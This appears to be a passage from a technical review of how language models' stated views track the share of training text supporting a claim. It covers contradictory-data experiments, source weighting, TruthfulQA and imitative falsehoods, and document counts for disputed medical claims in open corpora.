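Suppose the corpus also contains 100 pages about a survey of the specialists. Ninety correctly report that 5% of them hold view B, and ten report an even split. After the prompt "Surveys of specialists find that", an ideal model gives the correct result 90% of the time if it samples, and every time if it picks the most likely answer. Its sampled figures for B average 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50%, or 9.5%. After "The cause is", the same model may still give B a probability of 51%.

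The model doesn't need to count specialists to do this. It learns the 5% as it would learn the height of a mountain. Its answer depends on how accurately people have written about the survey, and whether enough of them have written about it for the model to recall the result. There may be no survey on an obscure question.

However, knowing the survey result doesn't guarantee that a model will answer the direct question better. *Language Model Behavior* reports that models can draw inferences from a fact in their input that they fail to draw from the same fact learned in pretraining. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) found a large gap of this kind in *Taken out of context*. They trained GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked it to reply as each chatbot would. After training on 300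 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 did what the descriptions required at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% without training. Varied paraphrases raised this to 17%. Recalling the descriptions was much easier, and even the smallest models could do it with enough data.

A model might therefore report correctly that 95% of specialists reject B and still favour B when asked about the cause. The experiment used old models and didn't let them reason in writing before answering. Current assistants often reason in writing first, which gives them a chance to write down the survey result and then use it.

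### Training on contradictory text

The derivation does not take truth into account, but true claims might still have an advantage in practice, perhaps because they are easier to learn. Testing this requires making true and false claims equally frequent. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) used 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each appeared twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

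In one corpus the errors were random, so 6x + 15 − 4x might become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, all the errors for each type of problem followed a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on each corpus. The largest in this experiment had 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

An obvious test is to compare the correct solution with the wrong one and see which the model considers likelier, but this test is biased. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct, and can imagine ten possible errors. It gives the correct solution 50% and each error 5%, so the correct solution wins every comparison without the model preferring it. Krestnikov instead adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that his program could have generated:

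share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false_i))

A model that merely reproduces the corpus's frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many errors are possible.

| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a consistent false rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

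At 86 million parameters, correct solutions have a real but modest advantage over random errors. With a separate corpus, the score was 59.4%. It would have been 77.6% if each correct solution had been compared only with the error in the corpus. The smaller models' very low scores probably don't mean they prefer errors, because small models spread probability over solutions they have never seen. On a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters scored only 64.1% after training on a corpus with no errors.

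Correct solutions had no advantage over solutions that followed a consistent false rule, at any model size. Their scores fall slightly below 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter, and models tend to give shorter text a higher probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the scores were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The one exception was in another experiment, where a single false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Correct solutions scored 55.6% there at 86 million parameters, and Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

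He also withdraws three claims from the first version of the paper. One was that models filter out a false system more strongly when it needs a longer description. His evidence included an experiment in which going from one false rule to two raised the correct solutions' win rate from 47% to 79%. The new measure barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent gain came from dividing the false probability between two answers. The other two withdrawn claims were that correct answers do worse than chance against consistent errors and that their advantage over random errors appears at every size.

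The unequal-frequency experiments test the effect of text share more directly. With a consistent false rule, the smallest model assigned a higher probability to the false solution than to the correct one on 72% of problems when 60% of the text was false, and on 90% when 80% was false. These percentages count the problems on which the false solution was likelier, so they resemble the behaviour of a system that always gives the likeliest answer, and they can exceed the text share without contradicting the derivation.

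Krestnikov put one, two or four solutions with random errors beside each correct solution and measured the correct share for a model with 86 million parameters. If we treat the correct solution as the view of every expert, we can calculate λ for each case from the equation B = E + λ(T − E).

| Wrong solutions per problem | Correct solutions' text share | Correct share in the model | λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
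| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 0.80 |

For a consistent false rule at equal frequency, λ is about 1. The amount of text mattered most in both cases, and being correct helped only when the errors disagreed with one another. In the 95-to-5 example, being correct would therefore probably give little advantage if B's supporters all make the same claim, as people who share a popular misconception usually do. TruthfulQA, which is built around such misconceptions, tests for the same problem in ordinary language.

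This is a single-author preprint, and most of the text it uses is artificial mathematics. Krestnikov repeated the comparison with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, but with only two training runs per condition at the largest sizes. The correct share was 54.5% to 56.8% when the errors were random and 49.3% to 50.7% when they followed a consistent rule. No independent group seems to have replicated the work at a larger scale, and he makes no claims about commercial models. He also tried Wikipedia paragraphs with every name swapped consistently, so that "France" always became "Japan". The models again showed no preference for the originals.

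Unlike these, real falsehoods often conflict with other text in the corpus. A false claim about vaccines, for example, conflicts with hospital records, textbooks and death statistics. When Krestnikov added checks that linked the consistent false rule to other tasks, the correct solutions won 60.5% to 70.9% of comparisons. He measured this only by counting wins, which his other experiments show can mislead, so the result is only a hint that outside evidence helps.

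### Learning which sources to weight

So far we have assumed that every page counts equally. A model could portray the balance of expert opinion more accurately than the shares of text do if it learned *source weighting*, giving a statement more or less influence according to who made it. There is some reason to expect this, because pretraining rewards prediction and a reference work helps predict far more of other text than an invented story does.

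*Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the style of a text has this effect. The researchers invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, such as birthplace and employer. One set appeared in five texts in one style and the other in five texts in another style, so both were equally frequent. The researchers then trained Llama 2, an already pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, on these biographies and measured how often it assigned a higher probability to the details from each style.

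| Comparison | How often the first style won |
| --- | --- |
| Newspaper against novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report against novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper against social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report against social media | 59.1% |
| Good spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper against scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for formal text varied with the type of fact. The model favored newspapers over novels on 80.1% of birth dates but only 55.0% of employers. The preference also varied between models. Pythia, a research model of similar size, favored newspapers over social media 77.3% of the time, and larger versions of Pythia had a stronger preference than smaller ones.

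These preferences are also too weak to correct the imbalance in the 95-to-5 example. To bring B's 200 pages down to 5% of the total, the model would have to give each of them one twentieth of the weight of a page for A. If formal text had an advantage that large, the model would favor it in nearly every comparison. A contrarian institute can also easily publish its claims in the style of a scientific report.

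Li and colleagues think the preference comes from agreement with other text. They tested this by attributing conflicting biographies to groups of made-up newspapers and varying how many unattributed texts backed each group. With equal backing, the model had almost no preference. When one group had more backing, the model also favoured that group's claims about other people, where neither side had backing. Equal backing also erased the model's preference for newspapers over novels, and nine times as much backing for the novels reversed it.

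Source weighting therefore depends partly on volume. If many sites support one another's claims, a model may learn that their text is reliable because so much other text agrees with it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repetition can also reverse models' preferences among documents in their input. Li and colleagues used only artificial biographies and didn't run the experiment during pretraining, so the effect in a real corpus is unknown.

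Berglund and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-3 with two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source attached. These agreed with TechNews in a set proportion of cases and with BusinessNews in the rest. The researchers then asked the model about the remaining 20 chatbots.

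| How often TechNews was right | How often GPT-3 followed TechNews |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

GPT-3 followed TechNews 92% of the time even when TechNews had been right in only 75% of cases. This is close to what a good predictor should do without other information, but it means that a usually reliable source can also spread its mistakes. The test only required GPT-3 to recall a description. Early attempts to make it act on the more reliable source's description were inconclusive.

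*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tests whether a model's experience with a source changes how much it learns from that source's later statements. The researchers replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on questions and answers about them. The training text also included statements of who the aliases stood for, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each marked with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always matched the questions and answers, while statements with the other never did. In a second round of training, the model saw new statements with both tags but no new questions. It learned more from the statements with the previously reliable tag, even though nothing in the second round rewarded this.

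The effect was small but statistically clear, and it was stronger in larger models. When a tag was reliable 95% of the time, the model learned more from that tag's false statements than from the other tag's true ones. Being always wrong reduced a source's influence on the model but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one, which remains unexplained. Krasheninnikov and colleagues list their use of artificial data as a limitation. They also warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could come to look reliable if enough text supports them.

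### Labelling documents by source

In ordinary pretraining, a model often has to infer where a document came from, but developers can put the source at the top. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that adds each page's web address during the first 90% of pretraining and leaves it out for the rest, so that the model also works without one. Users can then steer the model by adding an address to a prompt. Wikipedia's address made toxic output several times less likely, and the address of an invented quiz site raised accuracy on commonsense questions by 6 percentage points. Tests with scrambled addresses helped to show that the method works mainly by grouping documents from the same source, and that the meaning of the address matters less.

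In the formula for different prompts, an address changes P(k | prompt), the weight on each kind of document. Somebody still has to choose a good address, because the address doesn't indicate which sources are right.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that training with web addresses sped up learning, while scores for educational quality and labels for topic made no noticeable difference to its speed. A model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark results of one trained on 100 billion without them. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels improved performance on long prompts but not on short ones, because the model became worse at identifying the kind of document from a small amount of text. Many users type a single short question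 and no source. These experiments measured general performance, and how labels affect a model's account of expert opinion remains an open question.

### Do refutations teach the claim they refute?

B's text share drops from 51% to 41% only if each of the 100 rebuttals counts fully for A. But a rebuttal usually has to state B's claim, and the model trains on those words too. Unlike an ideal learner, a real model may not fully distinguish "B is true" from "it is false that B".

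*Believe It or Not* (2025) reports a strong version of this problem in models trained on artificial documents that supported a false claim but opened with a warning that the contents were false. The models still moved towards the claim. More prominent warnings didn't help, and neither did a longer one that specified which parts were false, except when the claim was wildly implausible. Warnings in artificial conversations had the same limited effect.

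In a small side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the meaningless tags with "is" and "is not". When asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on the "is" statements than on the "is not" statements. When asked about that person's attributes, such as their country, it did no better on the "is" statements.

Unlike a false document with a warning on top, a real fact-check gives reasons and normally states the correct answer, so it should help A more than these results suggest. There is little direct evidence on how much more. In the 95-to-5 example, if a quarter of each rebuttal's influence went to B, B's effective share would be 46% instead of 41%. If half went to B, its share would be 51%, the same as without the rebuttals.

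## What do imitative falsehoods show?

Most of the training experiments described so far used invented facts or artificial mathematics. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for the same problem in models trained on real web text, using a benchmark of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. It defines an *imitative falsehood* as a false answer that has high likelihood under a model's training text.

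An imitative falsehood differs from an error of ignorance. When GPT-3 was asked to multiply 1,241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643. This mistake is unlikely to be common on the web, so the model had failed to learn multiplication from its text. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Many people believe this, and a model could repeat it because it had learned its text well. Better learning should fix the multiplication, but it could make the answer about knuckles more likely.

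Almost no specialists believe the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, so any support a model gives these misconceptions must come from something other than expert opinion.

### How TruthfulQA works

Lin and colleagues wrote the questions in 38 categories that include health, law, finance and conspiracies. They started with questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more without first testing them on GPT-3.

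Each model answered in its own words, always choosing the most likely next token. The researchers rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. They gave each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score between 0 and 1 ("mostly true" scored 0.9), and counted an answer as truthful if it scored at least 0.5. They judged claims literally, so the claim that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck counted as false, even though the superstition exists. Answers that asserted nothing false, such as "I have no comment", counted as truthful, so the researchers also rated whether each answer was informative.

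The best result came from GPT-3 with a prompt about a professor who researches each answer carefully and avoids common myths. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. One person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access and a suggested two minutes for each, scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. One person's answers can't be used to estimate how many people believe the myths. Another outside researcher chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the benchmark on seven.

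### Inverse scaling

Larger models usually predict text better, so if popular errors are common in their training text, a larger model should repeat more of them. Lin and colleagues call this *inverse scaling*. It follows from the training objective, which pulls a model towards the frequencies in its corpus whether or not the text is true.

GPT-3's results fit the prediction. The last two columns in this table follow from the published percentages.

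| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Truthful and informative | False and informative | True share of informative answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 58.5% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 67.0% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 76.2% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 79.4% | 19% |

The largest model was also less truthful than the smallest in GPT-Neo/J, a family of open models with a different training corpus. The smallest was truthful on 43.6% of the questions and the largest on 26.8%. The decline in GPT-2 was smaller, from 35.4% to 29.3%.

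However, the smallest GPT-3 often avoided falsehood by giving uninformative answers. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it said only that you smash a mirror, while the largest version said you get seven years of bad luck. At every size, about one in five informative answers was true. So as GPT-3 grew, popular errors mostly replaced uninformative answers, and the percentage of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly. The larger models were less truthful by the benchmark's definition, but these figures don't show that they lost correct answers that the smaller ones gave.

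Larger models also did worse when they couldn't evade the question, so evasion can't be the full explanation. In a multiple-choice version, Lin and colleagues compared the likelihoods that a model assigned to the true and false reference answers. The largest GPT-Neo/J scored 12% below the smallest, and no model did significantly better than random guessing.

### Trivia and paraphrases

The models might also have failed because the questions were oddly worded. To check this, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. GPT-3 answered that fortune cookies originated in China, which the benchmark counts as false, but it correctly placed the origin of chocolate chip cookies in the United States. In every model family, larger models did better on these trivia questions.

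The researchers also reworded the original questions with a paraphrasing program and edited the results. GPT-3's answer to both wordings of one question was that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds. Overall, the scores barely changed, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models still did worse than the smaller ones. An automatic judge scored the answers to the paraphrased questions, but its ratings had matched human ratings 90–96% of the time for most of the models in validation.

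Together, the checks make it unlikely that odd wording caused most of the errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't so easily rule out weaknesses that depend on a question's meaning.

### Does the volume of text cause the errors?

TruthfulQA doesn't establish that most web pages on a topic support the false answer, because Lin and colleagues never counted documents. They inferred from the models' behavior that the false answers were likely given the training text. When they compiled false reference answers, they searched the web for common misconceptions, superstitions and conspiracies about many of the topics. But a search for "common misconceptions" finds plenty of pages that debunk the claim, so finding a falsehood easily doesn't mean most pages support it.

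*DISCO* (2025) gives an example that would fit the volume hypothesis well. When asked which company makes the objectively best razor, models often answer "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data. Slogans can be common in a corpus even if no specialist agrees with them. This explanation is plausible, but again no count supports it.

Filtering questions against one model also distorts the results. The largest GPT-3 averaged a truth score of about 0.14 on the filtered questions (calculated from the published averages) and 0.28 on the unfiltered ones. The largest GPT-Neo/J, which wasn't used for the filtering, scored about 0.24 and 0.29. GPT-3's headline result therefore makes it look worse on misconceptions than it was. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) found that other GPT-3 models also did significantly better on the unfiltered questions, and noted that the model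 used for the filtering is no longer available.

Inverse scaling also appears on the unfiltered questions, though less consistently. GPT-3's score fell from 0.38 at the smallest size to 0.26 at 6.7 billion parameters, then rose to 0.28 at 175 billion. The GPT-Neo/J models fell from 0.38 to 0.29.

A falsehood can also be likely only in the context a question evokes. GPT-3 answered that broomsticks can be used for flying. Hardly anyone asserts this as fact, but it appears in stories about witches, and writers who mention broomsticks are often telling such a story. Similarly, people who write about smashing a mirror often have the superstition in mind. The false answer could make up a small share of all text on a subject and still be the most likely continuation of the question.

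GPT-3's truthfulness depended heavily on the prompt. The same model answered 20.4% of the questions truthfully with the standard prompt, 58.1% with the professor prompt, and 12.5% with a prompt that gave a conspiracy theorist's answers to earlier questions. The training text was the same each time, so the overall share of it that makes a given claim can't explain these differences.

Much of the professor's advantage came from declining to answer, which the prompt asked the model to do when in doubt. False informative answers fell from 79% to 42%, while true informative ones rose from 18% to 21%. Random refusals would have reduced both, so GPT-3 must have had some information about which of its likely answers were dubious, even though it normally gave them anyway.

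### Truthful and untruthful types of author

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest where that information comes from. Authors who are usually right tend to share traits such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to group them into a type, or *persona*, and group unreliable authors into another. It would then infer from a question which type of author is likely to answer it, and continue the text as that type would.

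In one experiment, Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a 2023 model trained to follow instructions. Before the model began each answer, they used a simple classifier trained on its internal activations to predict whether the answer would be truthful. The classifier reached about 65% on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms. This was better than chance, and the predictions improved as the model read more of the question. The classifier could be detecting the type of author, but, as they recognise, it could also be detecting a false premise in the question.

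Next they trained Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions had no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about the climate. They also trained it on false answers, and on two ordinary question sets, TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The last column gives results on 83 questions from a different collection of misconceptions.

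| Alpaca's extra training | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | Other misconceptions, human ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

The jump from 39% to 74% is striking, especially since training on ordinary questions gave no such benefit. Training on a quarter as many examples worked about as well, which suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to answer truthfully. But the gain on the other misconceptions was only five points, and each score had a margin of error of more than ten. Joshi and colleagues note in a footnote that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to contradict the question. The damage from training on false answers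 clearly carried over to the other misconceptions.

They tested the role of the corpus itself by training small models from scratch on arithmetic. Each operation symbol had a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, applying the symbol to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. Every equation began with a label for its author. In one corpus, some authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and the rest used them at most 20% of the time. In the other, each author was reliable on some operations and unreliable on others.

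The researchers then gave the models equations by new authors, covering three of the four operations, and tested the models' predictions for the fourth. When the corpus had clear groups, the models predicted that each author would be as right or wrong on the fourth operation as on the first three. Without the groups, the predictions showed no clear pattern, although every correct answer appeared somewhere in the corpus. Classifiers could also recover both the true and the false answer from the models' activations, which suggests that the models computed both and then selected one.

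Real corpora are messier, because documents don't consistently name their authors and reliable authors don't agree on everything. Joshi and colleagues also point out that the true and false meanings in their corpus were equally easy to compute.

If the explanation is right, the volume of text still matters, but within each type of author. The formula for different prompts then applies again, with types of author as the kinds of document. The type a model treats as reliable may still be wrong, because sources can come to look reliable by agreeing with one another, as Li and colleagues showed with made-up newspapers.

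### What happened as models improved

Lin and colleagues added results for newer models to their paper. Some of these, such as InstructGPT, had learned from human preferences, WebGPT could search the web, and Gopher's training data included more scientific text. The largest of these models did better than the original GPT-3, and scores rose with size again, but slowly. If the rise had continued in a straight line, an InstructGPT with 10²⁰ parameters would have scored 48% on the multiple-choice questions, against an estimated 95% for people. Progress was faster than this, as Lin and colleagues had expected.

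Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found a similar reversal on ten tasks from a contest for problems on which larger models did worse. On average, performance fell and then rose as models grew. They suggest that medium-sized models perform an easier, distracting task instead of the intended one, and that the largest models can ignore the distraction. But *Inverse Scaling* (2023), the contest organisers' own paper, reports that the largest models still did worse than the smallest on some of these tasks. TruthfulQA is a separate benchmark, so these results show only that such a trend can reverse.

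By January 2025, the tendency of larger models to score worse had reversed on TruthfulQA as well. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported that scores now seemed to improve with size even in base models, although they were unsure whether this would hold for answers in a model's own words. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be probably close to human performance. Base models still scored well below post-trained models of similar general ability. Post-training thus seems to remove many imitative falsehoods, but it can't be the reason that larger base models improved.

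This counts against a simple version of the volume hypothesis, which predicts that models repeat popular errors more often as they fit the corpus better. Beyond some point, that was no longer true. Larger models may be better at inferring what kind of author would answer a question. The corpora also changed, and later ones may have included more pages that debunk the myths.

Training data may now include TruthfulQA too. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchMarker* that 47% of its questions appear word for word online, and that such exposure tends to inflate scores on the benchmarks they examined. A model that has seen the answers can score well even if it still repeats the misconceptions elsewhere.

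### Criticisms of the benchmark

The original multiple-choice version was flawed in a more basic way, because a model could eliminate some wrong answers just by comparing the options. If two of the options are that Walt Disney's body is frozen and that it is in suspended animation, neither can be the only correct answer, so a model can rule out both without knowing anything about Disney. In the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a model using simple tricks like this could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the question.

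Evans and colleagues responded with a version that gives each question one true and one false option. They argued that models had probably not been using the tricks, because nearly all models scored higher with two options than with the full set. This is weak evidence, since random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 22% with the original ones. The revision also removed outdated questions. *HalluLens* (2025), published a few months later, criticises the original benchmark for wrong or outdated reference answers.

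Having two options didn't entirely solve the problem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six surface features, including length and counts of negative and hedging words, to classify the revised answers as true or false without seeing the questions. Their simple classifier was right 68.9% of the time. Negation was the most useful feature, as one would expect when the true answer is often that a popular belief is wrong.

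To test whether this matters, they had a language model write 131 new questions on the same topics, in which the false answers were long, cautious and negative, and the true answers were plain assertions. A classifier built on Llama 3.2, a small open model, chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time after training on the full TruthfulQA. It reached 45.0%, still below chance, after training on 476 questions selected to reduce the surface clues. Training on TruthfulQA can therefore make a classifier favour sceptical wording, which is another reason to be careful with Joshi and colleagues' jump to 74%.

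*Safetywashing* (2024) adds a criticism based on how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. Evans and colleagues accept that the highest scorers on TruthfulQA are now often the most capable models overall, but reply that a good score requires both knowledge and a tendency to use it truthfully. If every developer had instilled that tendency, the remaining differences would mostly reflect knowledge.

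### Recent tests of common misconceptions

The benchmark is now a poor guide to the strongest models. Namjoo and colleagues report that in May 2026 the best score on one public leaderboard was 66.9%, from Granite 3.3, which has only 8 billion parameters. The developers of the largest models have apparently stopped submitting results there.

In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, Koopman and Zuccon (2025) asked models to label 50 statements true or false. The statements came from a book on myths in popular psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 accepted 8% of the myths, Llama 3.3 accepted 22% and GPT-4o accepted 24%. An earlier study of psychology students reported acceptance rates of 51% and 63%, and an older study of 829 people found 43%.

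So these models endorsed popular myths much less often than people did, though they generally accepted more myths when the user began with "I truly believe". They could also argue for most of the myths on request, and refused for only eight of the 50. This suggests that a model can learn a popular claim without endorsing it when asked whether it is true.

Koopman and Zuccon can't say whether the models' training data contained more refutations than endorsements, because most developers don't disclose that data. All four models also date from mid-2025 or earlier. The strongest models of 2026 might well do better, but published tests of them on common misconceptions seem to be rare.

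### From popular myths to divided specialists

When nearly every specialist rejects a claim, E is about 0 and the equation from the start reduces to B = λT. Suppose we treat Gemini's 8% as its portrayed balance. If 60% of the relevant documents supported the myths, λ would be about 0.13. If only 10% did, it would be 0.8, close to the strong hypothesis. The same good score fits either case, because nobody has measured T for these myths. (The 8% is also a fraction of myths accepted, which is not quite the same as how an answer divides its support.)

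Many pages exist specifically to debunk famous myths, and Lin and colleagues took some of their true answers from Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions. A model can learn that a claim is a myth as it would learn any other fact. Most expert disputes lack comparable pages. When a fifth of specialists dissent on a question, there may be no page that gives the proportion, and people on both sides may write in the same journals in the same style, so inferring a reliable type of author would not help much. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text by what most experts in a field agree on, so their explanation is of little use where experts are evenly split.

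The scoring doesn't suit questions that divide experts either. On the minimum wage, which split Koehler's panel of economists almost evenly, a benchmark with one true and one false option would have to mark one camp wrong. "I have no comment" would count as truthful on TruthfulQA, but the user would learn nothing from it about the division. A model that learned to reject anything that sounds like a popular belief could do very well on myths while understating a minority position that many specialists take seriously.

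Koopman and Zuccon's list has this problem. It includes the claims that psychiatric labels stigmatise and harm people and that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups, and the scoring treats both as false. Researchers have defended versions of each, and whether they are true depends largely on what "harm" and "biased" mean. Some of the 8% to 24% may therefore be reasonable answers to debatable questions.

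A poor score on popular myths is still a bad sign, since a model that repeats claims almost no specialist accepts is unlikely to do better where the evidence is subtler. A good score is much weaker evidence of how a model will handle contested questions. When Lin and colleagues introduced TruthfulQA, they warned that a model can do well on it without being truthful in a specialised domain.

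## Do answers follow the counts found in real training data?

Without document counts, we can't tell from a model's score on common myths how closely its answers follow its training text. A direct test has to measure both the share of a corpus that makes a claim and the answers of a model trained on that corpus. Most developers keep their corpora private, so researchers can run this test on only a few open models. They have done so, or come close, for disputed medical claims, for the groups that diseases affect most, and for opinions of the Chinese government.

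### Counting claims in a corpus

Infini-gram, one of the main tools for this work, counts how often an exact sequence of words occurs in an indexed corpus. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used it to search the training corpora of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. A query takes about thirty milliseconds, but the counts are easy to misread. They are minimums, because the tool excludes copies that differ from the query by even a curly quotation mark or a line break. Searches work much better for single sentences than for paragraphs, and a search for a 140-word paragraph typically finds nothing. A result of zero may also mean that the index was offline. The OLMo 2 index leaves out a separate mix of text used at the end of pretraining.

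Exact matching could also favour a side that repeats a slogan, because searching for typical phrases will miss more documents from a side that varies its wording.

Another tool, WIMBD ("What's In My Big Data?"), counts and retrieves the documents that contain a set of keywords. Neither tool shows whether a document supports a claim, so a person or a model has to read a sample. A page that contains "vaccines" and "autism" may assert a link, deny it, or mention the two words in unrelated paragraphs.

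### Twelve disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal combined WIMBD with this kind of reading in *Diagnosing our datasets*, the source of the 61% figure for fluoride and cancer. For each of 12 claims, they collected the documents that contained both keywords and looked for up to 100 in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, then labelled each of these close matches as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. With s, a and u as the numbers of documents under each label, the supporting share is

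R = s / (s + a)

and the estimated number of supporting documents in the whole corpus is

N = s / (s + a + u) × ρ × N_total

where N_total is the number of documents with both keywords and ρ is the fraction of the examined documents in which the keywords were close together. Suppose 100,000 documents contain both keywords, a quarter of those examined are close matches, and GPT-4o labels 20 of 100 as supporting, 30 as opposing and 50 as unclear. The supporting share is then 40%, and the estimated count is 0.2 × 0.25 × 100,000, or 5,000. R is a text share that leaves out unclear documents.

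The table gives the results for Dolma and the shares in RedPajama, an open reconstruction of the training data for Meta's LLaMA models. The column of opposing documents is calculated from the published shares and counts.

| Claim | Supporting share, Dolma | Supporting documents, Dolma | Opposing documents, Dolma | Supporting share, RedPajama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 | 170 | 54% |
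| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 3,200 | 56% |
| Gerson therapy (a diet) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 6,600 | 57% |
| Antiperspirant causes breast cancer | 43% | 1,800 | 2,400 | 47% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 102,000 | 25% |
| Ivermectin treats COVID-19 | 30% | 27,000 | 63,000 | 35% |
| Masks reduce oxygen | 29% | 390 | 950 | 33% |
| Chelation (removing metals from the body) treats autism | 23% | 990 | 3,300 | 24% |
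| Chelation treats cancer | 20% | 780 | 3,100 | 0% |
| 5G causes COVID-19 | 13% | 7,000 | 47,000 | 4% |
| MMS (a bleach sold as a cure) treats autism | 6% | 120 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 7,900 | 10% |

For claims that hardly any specialists accept, the average supporting share is about 32% in Dolma and 29% in RedPajama. In the corpora that developers use, these claims therefore have more support in the text than among experts. The supporting documents came mainly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research. Well-supported claims also meet opposition. In Dolma, 17% of the documents that took a side on whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is safe and effective opposed the claim, often with personal stories.

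These shares are rough estimates. Even if all 100 documents had taken a side, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 points from sampling alone. The actual margin is larger because a substantial fraction of the documents were unclear, many of them low-quality near-duplicates such as long lists of terms. So the true share for Gerson therapy, estimated at 52%, could easily be below half, and the difference between 66% and 61% means little.

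### From documents to answers

Jia and colleagues then questioned four models trained to follow instructions. OLMo Instruct was trained on Dolma, Flan-T5 on an older corpus called C4, and Alpaca on LLaMA's data. The corpus for the fourth, LLaMA 3.1 Instruct, is undisclosed. They asked each model a direct question about every claim ("Is there any evidence that X causes Y?") and one that presupposed the claim ("How does X cause Y?"). One of the researchers rated all the answers.

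| Type of question | Denied the claim | Neutral | Supported the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 85% | 4% | 10% |
| Presupposes the claim | 54% | 13% | 31% |

The models did far better on direct questions than they would be expected to if they simply copied their training text. But changing the question tripled their support for the claims, even though the training data was the same. A group of models with extra medical training did worse than the general models on direct questions, supporting 17% of the claims, and slightly better on the changed questions, supporting 27%.

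### Why share predicts better than count

In the table, Dolma has about 330 documents claiming that magnets treat arthritis and about 330 claiming that vaccines contain microchips. Supporting documents make up 66% of those that take a side on the magnet claim, but only 4% on the microchip claim. OLMo Instruct, Alpaca and Flan-T5 all failed to deny the magnet claim, but every general model denied the microchip claim when asked directly. If answers depended only on the raw count, the models would have answered both claims the same way.

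We would expect this from the loss function, which pushes a model towards relative frequencies. Documents that deny a link between vaccines and autism outnumber the 46,000 that assert one by more than two to one.

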